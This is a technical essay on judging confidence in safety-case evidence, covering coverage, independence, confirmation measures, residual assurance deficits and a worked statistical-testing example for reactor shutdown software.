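Coverage is the proportion of the goal that the evidence addresses. In an example from Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, a software component depends on four resources, such as buffers and device registers, and an analysis deals with two of them, so its coverage is 50 per cent. A second analysis with 50 per cent coverage may not bring the total to 100, since it may deal with the same two. Safety case authors therefore need a list of everything that should be covered before they can add up percentages. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly want that list to contain the possible causes of the hazard. If the hazard is that a function never runs, the list should include any path through the code that fails to call the function and any way the system could fail to schedule the component. Measuring the proportion of code that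 the tests exercised might not reveal either problem.

Hawkins and Kelly also consider the depth of evidence, which is the level of design detail it addresses. Integration testing examines how parts of a program work together, not the structure of their code, so it cannot support a claim about that structure.

Test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. Hawkins and Kelly give the example of a failure analysis that assumes robust partitions between parts of a system, so that a failure in one cannot spread to another. The analysis is suitable evidence only if the finished system has those partitions. No test reproduces service perfectly, and SCSC asks authors to justify the differences. Some are harmless or even help the claim, such as testing at twice the force expected in service. Others work against it, such as testing a metal part at room temperature when it becomes brittle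 in the cold. A list that states whether each difference helps or works against the claim is more useful than a general statement that the test was representative.

### Weaver's account of sufficient evidence

Weaver, McDermid and Kelly wrote before anyone at York had proposed a separate confidence argument. They judged whether evidence was sufficient by its relevance, coverage and independence. Relevance and coverage would now come under appropriateness. They did not treat trustworthiness as a characteristic in its own right, although backing evidence addressed much of it. They were considering another characteristic, called "integrity" or "thoroughness".

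Independence here means how far items of evidence follow different approaches, whereas Hawkins and Kelly were concerned with whether the testers were independent of the developers. Two methods are *conceptually* independent if they rest on different theories, for example if one team analyses the code without running it and another runs it. They are *mechanistically* independent if they apply the same theory in different ways, such as testing a program on an ordinary computer and then on the hardware it will use in service. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly consider conceptual independence more significant. For a safety-critical goal, they recommend at least two items of evidence that are conceptually independent, and preferably mechanistically independent too. Both items can still be wrong if the teams worked from the same incorrect diagram of the program.

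In a later paper, Weaver and colleagues explain how evidence makes a claim credible in terms of assurance, which they define as a qualitative statement of the degree of confidence that a claim is true. Assurance depends on how likely the premises are to be true and how far they entail the conclusion. These two factors are close to trustworthiness and appropriateness. Because assurance depends on both, strength in one cannot make up for a complete lack of the other.

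They also distinguish two ways that several items of evidence can support one claim. In *linked* support, each item addresses a different part of the claim, so the argument fails if any is missing. A stress test for steady loads and a fatigue analysis for vibration are linked, and a flaw in either leaves part of the claim unsupported. In *convergent* support, each item addresses the whole claim separately, as two separate fatigue analyses would. The pattern by Hawkins and colleagues does not require an author to state which kind of support the argument relies on, although this affects how much a flaw in one item matters.

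### What was measured and what it means

Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for assurance cases, builds a similar division into the argument itself. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that using evidence generally takes two steps. The first leads from the evidence to a claim about "something measured", which describes what the evidence is. The second leads from that claim to one about "something useful", which describes what the evidence means.

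For the stress test, the measured claim could be that component 1147 carried the rated force for an hour, and the useful claim could be that components of this design tolerate the defined operating forces. Doubts about trustworthiness mostly affect the step from the evidence to the measured claim, and doubts about appropriateness mostly affect the step from the measured claim to the useful claim. SCSC's publications differ on whether the goal above a solution should be about the evidence or the system, and Assurance 2.0 avoids the choice by including a claim about each.

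To support the measured claim, authors package the evidence with its provenance and a description of the methods and tools. They then cite a theory that explains why the measured claim justifies the useful claim. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of MC/DC, a demanding measure of test coverage that requires testers to show that each condition in a program's decisions can affect the outcome by itself. The measured claim is that tests based on the requirements achieved this coverage, and the useful claim is that the code contains no unintended functions. Roughly, if testers derived every test from a requirement and the tests exercised all the code, there should be no code that does something the requirements don't call for.

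Bloomfield and Rushby keep such theories outside the argument, so that experts can assess each one separately and many safety cases can cite it. An author then only has to show that the theory is suitable and that the case applies it properly. This saves work, but an error in a popular theory would weaken every case that relied on it.

The theory matters because what is measured can differ greatly from the property of interest. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast the percentage of objects that a vision system identifies correctly in tests with the safety of an autonomous car. A case from the Second World War shows how accurate data can mislead when nobody examines how the measurement relates to the property. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes and had counted the bullet holes in those that returned. There were 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in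 the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the data excluded planes that had not returned. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the counts showed where a plane could be hit and still get home, so the engines needed the armour.

The counts were correct, but the measured claim should have been about damage that planes survive. Field reports can mislead engineers in the same way if they come only from customers whose equipment still works.

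### Measuring how much the evidence adds

A natural way to express confidence in a claim C, given evidence E, is the probability P(C | E). But this may be high because the reader was already confident before seeing the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend confirmation measures, which estimate how much difference the evidence makes. They present three:

Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

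L-Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E) ]

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The measure named after the economist John Maynard Keynes compares the probability of the claim after seeing the evidence with its probability before. L-Keynes compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is overall. The two measures are equal by Bayes' theorem, so if an assessor estimates both and gets different answers, some of the estimates are inconsistent. Good's measure, which comes from the statistician I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. For all three measures, zero means the evidence is irrelevant and a negative number means it counts against the claim.

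Suppose a component has a 0.5 probability of being strong enough. A strong component passes a test with probability 0.99 and a weak one with probability 0.2. Of 200 such components, about 100 are strong and 99 of those pass, while 20 of the 100 weak ones also pass. So 99 of the 119 that pass are strong, and a pass raises the probability from 0.5 to about 0.83. In an easier test, strong components still pass with probability 0.99, but weak ones pass with probability 0.9. Then 90 weak components pass, and a pass raises the probability only to 99 out of 189, or about 0.52. The easier test is almost useless because weak components pass it nearly as often as strong ones.

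The table adds a case in which the engineers were already 95 per cent confident. The logarithms are to base 10.

| Probability before | Chance that a weak component passes | Probability after a pass | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.832 | 0.221 | 0.695 |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.524 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.989 | 0.018 | 0.695 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.954 | 0.002 | 0.041 |

The last row shows why P(C | E) can be misleading. The engineers are more than 95 per cent confident after a test that gave them almost no information.

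Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that different measures can rank evidence differently, but they expect the measures to agree when the confirmation is strong. The table gives some reason to doubt this. By Keynes's measure, the demanding test adds less for engineers who start at a probability of 0.95 than the easy test does for those who start at 0.5. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, Keynes's measure is at most 0.022 for engineers who start at 0.95. Engineers generally test components that they expect to pass, so high starting probabilities are common.

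The same limit affects one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples. They suggest that experts could give their estimates in words, with "neutral" standing for 0.5 and "confident" for 0.9. A move from neutral to confident gives a Keynes measure of 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm", but the highest possible value from a neutral start is 0.30. Good's measure gives 0.95 for the same change. Good's measure is better for judging a test because it depends on how often strong and weak components pass, not on what the assessor believed beforehand. To use it, the assessor also has to estimate how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

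These measures combine trustworthiness and appropriateness in one number. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the laboratory mixed up the parts and tested a different one, which passes with probability 0.99. The chance of a pass when the intended component is weak rises from 0.2 to 0.279 (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.99), and a pass now raises the probability that the component is strong enough from 0.5 to only 0.78. The chance of a pass when the component is weak would also rise if the test might miss some kinds of weakness. The combined number can help an author choose between tests, but it does not show whether to improve the record-keeping or the test itself.

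The mathematics also shows when further evidence is worth having. If E1 is the evidence so far and E2 is new, then:

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The right-hand side is largest when E2 is unlikely given E1 alone but likely given both E1 and the claim. If a weak component that has passed the stress test once would pass it again 95 per cent of the time, a second pass raises the probability of the claim only from 0.83 to 0.84. Passing a different kind of test, one that catches four out of five of the weak components that pass the stress test, would raise it to 0.96. This supports Weaver, McDermid and Kelly's preference for conceptually independent evidence.

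Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that evidence for a claim that combines several statements must support every one of them. In their example, someone draws a card and sees that it is an ace. This raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, a Keynes measure of 1.11, but the probability that the card is red, which is part of that claim, is still one half. Similarly, a successful stress test can make it more likely that a component "tolerates steady loads and vibration" while providing no information about vibration.

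A common objection to such methods is that people are bad at estimating probabilities. In a well-known experiment, psychologists described a woman named Linda who had been active in causes such as social justice. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that confirmation measures suit human judgement, because people naturally judge how well evidence supports a claim, and the description does support the part about feminism. This is only partly reassuring, because the description does not support the claim that Linda works in a bank, so by Bloomfield and Rushby's own rule it fails to establish the combined claim. An assessor with the same instinct could accept the stress test as evidence about vibration.

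## When remaining doubt is acceptable

Some doubts about evidence survive every reasonable effort to remove them. The stress test might have a ten-minute gap in its log, or the laboratory might have run it only at room temperature. An author who leaves such a gap open has to argue that readers can tolerate it. Hawkins and colleagues provide for this in the last branch of their pattern. Their argument has these steps:

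1. The author has identified the assurance deficits.
2. For each deficit that remains, significant counter-evidence is sufficiently unlikely to exist (CC5).
3. The safety argument's sensitivity to that deficit is acceptably low (CC6).
4. Each residual deficit is therefore acceptable (CC4), and so are the residual deficits as a whole (CC3).

CC5 concerns how likely the doubt is to be justified, and CC6 concerns how much it would weaken the safety argument if it were. The fourth step also assumes that doubts acceptable individually are acceptable together, which is often false.

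### One claim or both

The pattern's diagram requires only one of the two claims ("at least 1-of-2"), while the text requires both. Under the diagram's rule, an author could rely on CC5 alone, which is reasonable only if they chose the standard for "sufficiently unlikely" with the consequences in mind. A one in a hundred chance might be tolerable for a part that rattles when it fails, but not for one that holds a door shut at altitude, so CC5 isn't really enough without considering the consequences. An author can rely on CC6 alone, because if the remaining evidence fully supports the goal, it doesn't matter how likely the doubt is to be justified.

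Requiring both claims causes a different problem. Some evidence, such as the only hazard list for a machine, has no substitute, and the safety argument is highly sensitive to any serious doubt about it. The author could then never accept such a doubt, however improbable, even though Hawkins and colleagues concede that nobody can normally remove every deficit.

A third reading fits the rest of their paper better. In the insulin pump example, they say authors need to "consider" both counter-evidence and sensitivity, and elsewhere they assess a deficit's risk from its likelihood and the damage it would do. On this reading, the author always discusses both and accepts the deficit if the combination is small enough. A low likelihood can make up for high sensitivity, but the reader can see that the author is relying on it.

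### Counter-evidence that nobody has looked for

To support CC5, an author must predict the result of an investigation that nobody has carried out. If the investigation would take little effort, it is better to do it. An engineer who wonders whether control flow analysis would find an infinite loop can usually run the analysis in less time than it would take to argue well about the probable result. CC5 is more useful when the investigation is impractical, for example because it would take twenty years of service.

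The best support is a positive reason to expect no counter-evidence. For the room-temperature test, the author might cite metallurgical data showing that this type of alloy stays tough far below the lowest service temperature, which gives the reader reason to expect that a cold test would have gone well.

Authors often rely instead on an absence of reported faults, as in the pump example, and this can be very weak support. Suppose a fault has a 50 per cent chance of appearing in use, a user who encounters it has a 50 per cent chance of recognising it, and the user's report has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the author. The author would then hear about a real fault only one time in eight, so an author who initially thought a fault was 20 per cent likely should still think it about 18 per cent likely after hearing nothing.

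An author can check whether the reporting system works by looking at the problems it has already recorded. If customers regularly report misprints in the manual and loose screws, the lack of reports about a serious fault is stronger evidence that it hasn't occurred. If the manufacturer has received no reports of any kind in five years, the most likely explanation is that nobody sends them. The author also needs to know how much the equipment has been used and whether it was used in the conditions in question, because a component that has worked only in heated factories has no record in the cold.

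Authors also have a motive to judge CC5 generously, since finding counter-evidence would create more work. SCSC warns of confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that fits their hypothesis and disregard the rest, and adds that they find it hard to criticise their own thinking. A reviewer with no stake in the schedule is therefore better placed to estimate what a missing test would have shown.

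### Other evidence that makes up for the gap

CC6 depends on other evidence in the safety case that addresses the same part of the claim as the doubtful item and doesn't share its flaw. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled how much a second line of evidence helps when the two lines may share a flaw. Their example was a safety system that should fail fewer than one in 1,000 times when it has to act. One line of evidence was 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other was formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. An error in the oracle could make the test results misleading, as could an error in the specification for the proof. These errors are likely to occur together, because a mistake in the specification can carry over into the oracle.

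For one set of expert beliefs, verification or testing alone left a 12 per cent doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5 per cent. Multiplying the two doubts, as if they were independent, would have given only 1.4 per cent. With less initial trust in the specification and oracle, adding the second line of argument hardly helped. Verification alone left a doubt of 23 per cent, testing alone 20 per cent, and both together 19 per cent.

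Littlewood and Wright also varied the link between the errors, keeping the chance of a wrong specification at 20 per cent and assuming that verification against a correct specification never goes wrong. The final doubt was 0.022 per cent if the oracle was always right when the specification was wrong, and 9.8 per cent, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle was always wrong in those cases. An author who writes only that "independent testing limits the sensitivity" therefore omits the most important fact, which is where the testers got their expected results.

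In some cases, favourable evidence from the second line reduced confidence. Littlewood and Wright assumed, as a precaution, that verification always succeeds against a wrong specification but sometimes fails against a correct one. A successful proof therefore makes a wrong specification slightly more likely. If a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, the proof also weakens the evidence from the tests. The effect needs a very strong correlation, and Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would produce it. But it shows that an author can't assume adding favourable evidence always reduces sensitivity.

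Authors can also count the same evidence twice. A safety case might cite a stress-test report and a design certificate that the manufacturer issued based on that report. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that an item of evidence adds nothing if it removes only concerns that another item already removes. In their example, three supporting claims deserve 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence. If the doubts about them are independent, the combined confidence is 99.7 per cent. If the claims overlap completely, it is only 90 per cent, so the remaining doubt is about 33 times as high.

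To check CC6, the author can cross out the doubtful item and everything that depends on the same data, tool or person, then see whether what is left supports the goal. The author should repeat this with all the deficits together, since losing both of two items may leave the goal unsupported even if losing either one would not.

### Doubts missing from the list

CC5 and CC6 apply only to identified deficits, and nobody can prove that a search found every deficit. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that, because nobody can know that a hazard list is complete, an argument over hazards establishes only that the engineers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

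The same limit affects their formula for the probability that a claim C is false:

P(not C) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

Deductiveness doubts are about whether the supporting claims cover every case, for example when a system can survive two faults but might suffer three. Evidential doubts are about the evidence, and interior doubts are about whether a logically valid step of reasoning applies to this system. The formula holds only if the author has correctly identified all the residual doubts. An author who overlooked half of them would add up fewer terms and get a lower figure, which would make the system appear safer than a thorough analysis would.

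A systematic search, such as the guide-word method that Hawkins and Kelly recommend, reduces this problem and leaves reviewers a record of the questions the author asked. But it covers only what is in the author's model of the process. If the model leaves out delivery from the workshop to the test rig, nobody will ask whether the courier delivered the right parts.

If two reviewers list their doubts separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many doubts both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch. If one reviewer lists 12 doubts, another lists 10, and only 3 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 3, or 40. The reviewers have found 19 different doubts, so about 21 may be missing. The true number is probably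 higher, because some doubts are harder to think of than others and both reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby let authors record a nonspecific concern, such as the possibility that a step of the argument needs a supporting claim that nobody has thought of. Recording the concern is more honest than leaving it out, but it is hard to fit into the 2011 pattern because an author who doesn't know what the doubt is about can't say how likely counter-evidence is or what it would damage.

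### Four ways to reduce a deficit

An author can try to reduce a deficit before accepting it. Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to do this. The last column of the table applies them to the stress test that the laboratory ran only at room temperature.

| Action | Example from Hawkins and colleagues | Stress test at room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | Add a hardware backup when it is impractical to show that the software is safe enough | Use an alloy that stays tough in the cold |
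| Change the operation | Limit the conditions of use | Forbid use below 5 °C |
| Change the safety argument | Add an independent source of evidence | Add an analysis of fracture at low temperatures |
| Add evidence to the confidence argument | Increase the coverage of functional tests | Repeat the test in a cold chamber |

Changes to the design or operation leave the gap in knowledge in place. If the operator forbids use below 5 °C, nobody learns how the component behaves at −20 °C, but the safety case no longer depends on knowing this. These changes also create claims that need their own evidence. A hardware backup has to start when the software fails, and a temperature limit works only if operators know the temperature and obey the rule.

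New evidence does fill the gap, but it may show that the component is too weak. Discovering this is good for safety, but an author with a deadline may be tempted to choose an action that avoids finding out. The boundary between the last two actions is also unclear. More functional tests provide evidence about the software itself, so by the rule that separates the two arguments, they could equally belong in the safety argument.

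SCSC's guidance repeats the four actions and says that authors may combine them, but it changes the claim that the actions support. In the 2011 paper, the residual uncertainties have to be "insufficient to cause concern", which an author could argue without acting on them. SCSC asks that the identified uncertainties "have been mitigated" until they are insufficient to cause concern. Taken literally, this requires action on every deficit, including trivial ones. SCSC probably doesn't intend that, since it also says that complete mitigation is not normally achievable and that authors have to judge when they can tolerate a deficit.

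### How much effort a doubt deserves

An author could collect evidence forever, so they need a point at which to stop. Hawkins and colleagues propose that the effort spent on a deficit should reflect the risk it carries. Experts would judge that risk by asking what chains of events could make the assertion false, how likely they are, and how badly a false assertion would damage the safety argument. An afternoon's work is enough for a gap in the log of a test that five other tests support, but a doubt about the only evidence for an emergency brake may justify months.

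Deciding how much confidence is sufficient is similar to deciding how far to reduce a risk. British operators have to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing each risk until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The comparison is useful because confidence also becomes more expensive as it grows, since the first hundred tests usually teach engineers more than the next hundred.

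However, ALARP compares a cost with a reduction in risk that engineers can often estimate, for example from accident statistics. Hawkins and colleagues accept that confidence is quantifiable in principle, but they argue that authors first have to reason in words about where the uncertainty comes from, unless the evidence is purely statistical. They leave any quantification to others. Under their rule, authors must therefore match effort to a quantity they may be unable to measure. The rule is hardest to apply to the largest gaps, because the less people know, the less reliably they can estimate the risk.

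Spending on a stronger guard makes a press safer, while spending on more evidence, such as another test of the guard, only shows how safe the press already is. The test benefits the operators if its result could lead someone to, for example, redesign the guard or refuse to approve the press. Its value therefore depends on which decisions are still open. A test done after the factory has shipped every press may have little value, even if the doubt is serious.

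ALARP, as British regulators apply it, also has an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. The effort rule has no such limit, so an author could work hard on a serious doubt, fail to resolve it, and still claim to have made a proportionate effort. A sensible version of the rule would add that if a serious doubt remains, the system should not go into service for that use.

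Applying the rule to one deficit at a time can also lead to too little effort. A static analysis tool may cost more than any single doubt about a program would justify, but it might resolve forty doubts at once, so the author should compare its cost with the risk from all forty.

With these changes, the rule works reasonably well for deciding which doubts to address first, since experts can often rank doubts they cannot measure. It is a weaker justification for leaving the remaining doubts unaddressed. Where experts can't estimate at all how likely a doubt is to be justified, the cautious course is to assume it is and check whether the safety case still holds.

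Inventing a number would be worse, as Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had serious concerns about how the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would behave in the cold, but could express them only qualitatively. Managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

SCSC's guidance omits the sentence about matching effort to risk but keeps the surrounding material almost unchanged. It lists a separate paper on proportionality as in preparation.

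### Residual doubts in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 sets a more demanding standard. Bloomfield and Rushby require the argument to be *indefeasible*, which means that its author has considered objections so thoroughly that no remaining doubt could credibly change the decision. Some doubts may remain, either because the author could not eliminate them or chose not to, and the author marks these as residual in the argument.

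When assessors check whether the argument is logically sound, they ignore the residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this looks odd, since the safety case author gains confidence that there are no faults by ignoring doubts that might reveal some. The author must therefore show that the risk from each doubt is below a threshold. That risk combines the likelihood that the author was wrong to set the doubt aside with the worst possible consequences. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these risks into four levels.

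| Level | Meaning | What the author does |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt exceeds the threshold by itself | Eliminates or mitigates it |
| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many could exceed it | Limits their number |
| Manageable | A class of minor doubts is below the threshold in total | Accepts the class |
| Negligible | Even many similar doubts are below the threshold in total | Accepts them |

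Bloomfield and Rushby's main example is static analysis. The tool may be unable to settle some questions about a program, and the people who then review them can make mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 such reviews might be acceptable but not 100. If each review had a 0.1 per cent chance of missing a real bug, the chance of at least one missed bug would be about 1 per cent for 10 reviews and 10 per cent for 100. Warnings about programming style may be negligible however many there are.

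The effect of many small errors depends on how they combine, so counting them is not always enough. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a self-driving car whose vision system misreads some scenes. A single misread frame may have no effect if the system reads the frames before and after it correctly. But the system may fail quite often if many different causes of misreading each last for a while, even though every cause is rare.

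The method improves on the 2011 pattern by making the author consider similar doubts together, and by setting a limit that no amount of effort can excuse exceeding. In CC6, Hawkins and colleagues ask how much a doubt would damage the argument, while Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much harm it could do in the world. For example, a doubt about the only evidence for a warning light's colour could ruin the argument about the colour without endangering anyone. A safety case author should ask both questions to find where the case is weak and judge how much each weakness matters.

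Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that experts use their judgement to set the threshold and assess the risks through a "best-efforts" review, and they admit that the consequences of some doubts are very hard to determine. For the static analysis reviews, they suggest that collecting statistics on how often human reviewers make mistakes may be the best available approach. This gives an estimate of how many bugs reviewers miss, but not of what those bugs would do.

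Bloomfield and Rushby are stricter about doubts over the reasoning. They say that if an author suspects that the supporting claims in a step don't establish the claim above them, the author has to investigate and eliminate the doubt, because the consequences could be serious. The 2011 pattern makes no exception for such doubts, so an author could use CC5 and CC6 to accept a doubtful inference like any other deficit.

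The four levels don't limit the total risk across classes of doubt. An author could have ten classes, each just below the threshold and therefore manageable, with a total risk almost ten times the threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula adds up doubts of every kind, so an author who follows it would also have to compare the total across all classes with the threshold.

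## A worked example with failure-free tests

Suppose a chemical plant relies on software to shut down its reactor when the temperature or pressure becomes dangerous. The safety argument contains the goal "The shutdown software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands", where a demand is any situation that calls for a shutdown. The solution supporting this goal is a report of 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. The plant and its records are fictional, but engineers have used the method on real protection software.

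*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear operator that volunteered to test its reactor's main protection system in this way, separately from the licensing process. The target was also 1 failure in 1,000 demands, which was modest because a simpler system without software provided a second line of defence. The operator planned 5,000 simulated demands and would accept no failures.

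The details match Sizewell B in the UK. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount its history in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported the original target of 1 in 10,000 with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be sufficient.

The fictional plant also has a hard-wired backup trip that can shut down the reactor without software. Partly for that reason, its regulator has agreed to accept the claim about the software at 95 per cent confidence.

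### Why 4,603 demands

Let p be the probability that the software fails on a demand. If demands are independent, the probability that it handles n of them correctly is (1 − p)^n. The testers want software with p = 0.001, which just misses the target, to have at most a 1 per cent chance of passing:

1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.99

0.999^n = 0.01

n = log 0.01 / log 0.999 = 4,602.9

They round this up to 4,603 tests. Littlewood and Strigini's *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997) gives the same formula to suppliers of the European Space Agency. The test also often rejects good software. A program that fails on 1 in 2,000 demands, half the rate the target allows, has only a 10 per cent chance of passing, and one that fails on 1 in 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance.

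Strictly, the 99 per cent describes the test, not the software. To treat it as the probability that the claim is true, an assessor must first judge how likely each value of p was before the test. Littlewood and Wright show that if all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand, the probability reaches 99 per cent after 4,602 passes, one fewer than in the calculation above. A different starting assumption would give a different result.

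The formula assumes that demands are independent and occur with the same probabilities in the tests as in service, that the oracle judges every response correctly, and that the testers used the installed version. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* lists similar conditions for evidence from hours of operation: an unchanged version, the same operating conditions and a perfect oracle.

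Independence can fail in several ways. Littlewood and Strigini mention data left in memory by an earlier run, periods when the computer is overloaded, and inputs that change so gradually that successive tests are nearly the same. Suppose the testers had run each situation ten times with tiny changes, so that all ten runs passed or failed together. The 4,603 runs would then give about as much evidence as 460 independent tests, which support a claim of only 1 in 100.

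*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a nuclear protection system and concludes that assuming independent tests can make reliability assessments extremely optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites later work in which even small departures from independence had a significant effect. The plant's testers therefore restart the software before every demand and choose each demand at random.

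### Support for the claims

The author supports the claim that the report is trustworthy (CC10) with the test rig's automatic log of every demand and response and a list of all earlier test campaigns (CC11). The list matters because, as Littlewood and Wright point out, software will eventually pass a 4,603-demand test if the testers keep repeating it. An engineer from outside the test team also used guide words to search the testing process for possible errors (CC12).

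The log has to include unexplained results. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, ran 10,000 simulated demands on a control system at a US test reactor and found one apparent failure, which they could not reproduce and traced to the test equipment. With no failures, 10,000 demands support a bound of 0.46 in 1,000 at 99 per cent confidence. Counting the incident as a failure would raise the bound to 0.66 in 1,000. Some software faults are also hard to reproduce, so an author who attributes a failure to the test equipment should give evidence.

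The claim that the report is appropriate evidence (CC20) needs support for both the type of test and the choice of demands (CC21). IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. For the choice of demands, the plant's testers followed the method that Littlewood and Wright describe. Using the probabilities expected in service, they drew a type of accident at random, such as a pipe break, and then its details, such as the size and location of the break. Engineers had checked the simulator against plant records.

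An engineer looked for deficits in appropriateness (CC22) by comparing the simulated demands with the plant's log of 240 past emergency shutdowns. The two searches found three serious deficits, which the author has to address under CC13 and CC23.

### An oracle that misses one failure in ten

The testers checked their oracle by giving it 200 deliberately wrong responses, and it flagged 180. A software failure therefore has about a 90 per cent chance of appearing in the results as a failure. Littlewood and Strigini correct for this by replacing p with 0.9p:

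1 − (1 − 0.9p)^4,603 = 0.99

This gives p = 0.00111, so the tests support a bound of only about 1.11 in 1,000 at 99 per cent confidence. Supporting the original bound would take about 5,115 tests, or 512 more. The author can instead keep the bound and the 4,603 tests, which lowers the confidence to 98.4 per cent. The regulator requires only 95 per cent, so the author can accept this deficit.

The correction works only if the oracle misses failures at random. If all 20 missed responses had been shutdowns that came slightly too late, the oracle might be unable to detect late shutdowns at all, and no number of extra tests would help. The testers would have to repair the oracle, but they could then use it to re-judge the recorded responses without rerunning the tests. In this example, the 20 missed responses had nothing obvious in common.

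### A possible mix-up of versions

According to the report, the testers used the installed version, but someone wiped the test computer before anyone compared the digital fingerprints of the tested and installed programs. The configuration engineer estimates from the remaining records a 1 per cent chance that the testers loaded a different version.

The author gives no credit to tests of the wrong version, reads the 0.99 as a probability, and treats the two doubts as independent. Confidence in the claim is then 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same multiplication when a step in an argument depends on a side condition. Longer testing on the same computer could not have brought confidence back to 0.99, because even perfect results would be multiplied by the 0.99 chance that they apply to the installed version. Including the imperfect oracle lowers confidence to about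 0.974, which still meets the regulator's requirement.

That percentage does not reveal how bad the software might be if the claim is false. Bishop and colleagues show that if an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is below y, the chance of failure on a random demand could be almost as high as

x + y − xy

For a perfect campaign, x is 0.01 and y is 0.001, so the result is about 1.1 per cent, or 11 times the target. This assumes the worst case, that software that misses the target fails on every demand. Littlewood and Wright likewise call it "dangerously misleading" to treat a claim with 99 per cent confidence as certain. The author therefore needs some evidence that the installed version is not extremely unreliable before accepting the doubt about versions. The tests that resolve the next deficit also provide this evidence.

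### Demands that nobody tested

The plant makes two products, but the simulator modelled the reactor making only product A. Of the 240 past shutdowns, 12 happened during production of product B, so about 5 per cent of real demands are of a kind that nobody tested. If the software failed on all of them, and on 1 in 1,000 of the others, its overall failure probability would be

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05095

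This is about 5.1 per cent, or 51 times the target. Nobody expects the software to perform so badly, but the report contains no evidence that it won't. Another million tests with product A would not help, so the claim is unsupported and the author cannot accept the deficit.

The quickest remedy is to restrict use. The operator stops making product B, and the author adds "while making product A" to the goal. The 4,603 tests then represent the demands the plant will face.

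To lift the restriction, the testers extend the simulator to product B and run new tests. If the software never fails with product A, it must fail on 2 per cent of product B demands to reach the overall limit, since 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Ruling out a 2 per cent failure rate at 99 per cent confidence takes log 0.01 / log 0.98 tests, which rounds up to 228. If the failures were split between the products in any other way, the two sets of tests together would be more likely to reveal them. With a perfect oracle, 228 new passes would therefore support the original claim at 99 per cent confidence.

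However, the 5 per cent share is estimated from only 12 events, and the true share could easily be 8 or 9 per cent. The author therefore asks for 500 tests. If the software passes them all, confidence in the claim stays above 98 per cent for any share up to 10 per cent, even with the imperfect oracle. It stays above 97 per cent after allowing for the possible mix-up of versions.

This time the testers record the program's digital fingerprint, so they know the 500 tests apply to the installed version. Passing them all would give 99 per cent confidence that its failure rate with product B is no more than about 1 in 100. Because the same code handles most of the work for both products, an extremely high failure rate with product A would also be unlikely. This makes the doubt about versions easier to accept.

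At five minutes per demand, the new tests take less than two days, while repeating the first campaign would take 16 days. If the plant can spare the test rig for that long, repeating the campaign is still the better choice, because it would remove the doubt about versions altogether.

### The finished argument

The list shows the argument after the software has passed the 500 new tests. Its claim numbers come from the pattern by Hawkins and colleagues. CC4 covers whether each residual deficit is acceptable, CC5 covers the likelihood of counter-evidence, and CC6 covers sensitivity.

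- **Goal:** The shutdown software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands
- **Solution:** Results of 4,603 tests with product A and 500 with product B, without a failure
- **Top confidence claim:** Sufficient confidence exists that these results support the goal (at least 95 per cent)
  - **CC10:** The results are trustworthy
    - **CC11, credible support:** automatic logs; a list of all test campaigns
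    - **CC12, deficits identified:** an outside engineer's guide-word review
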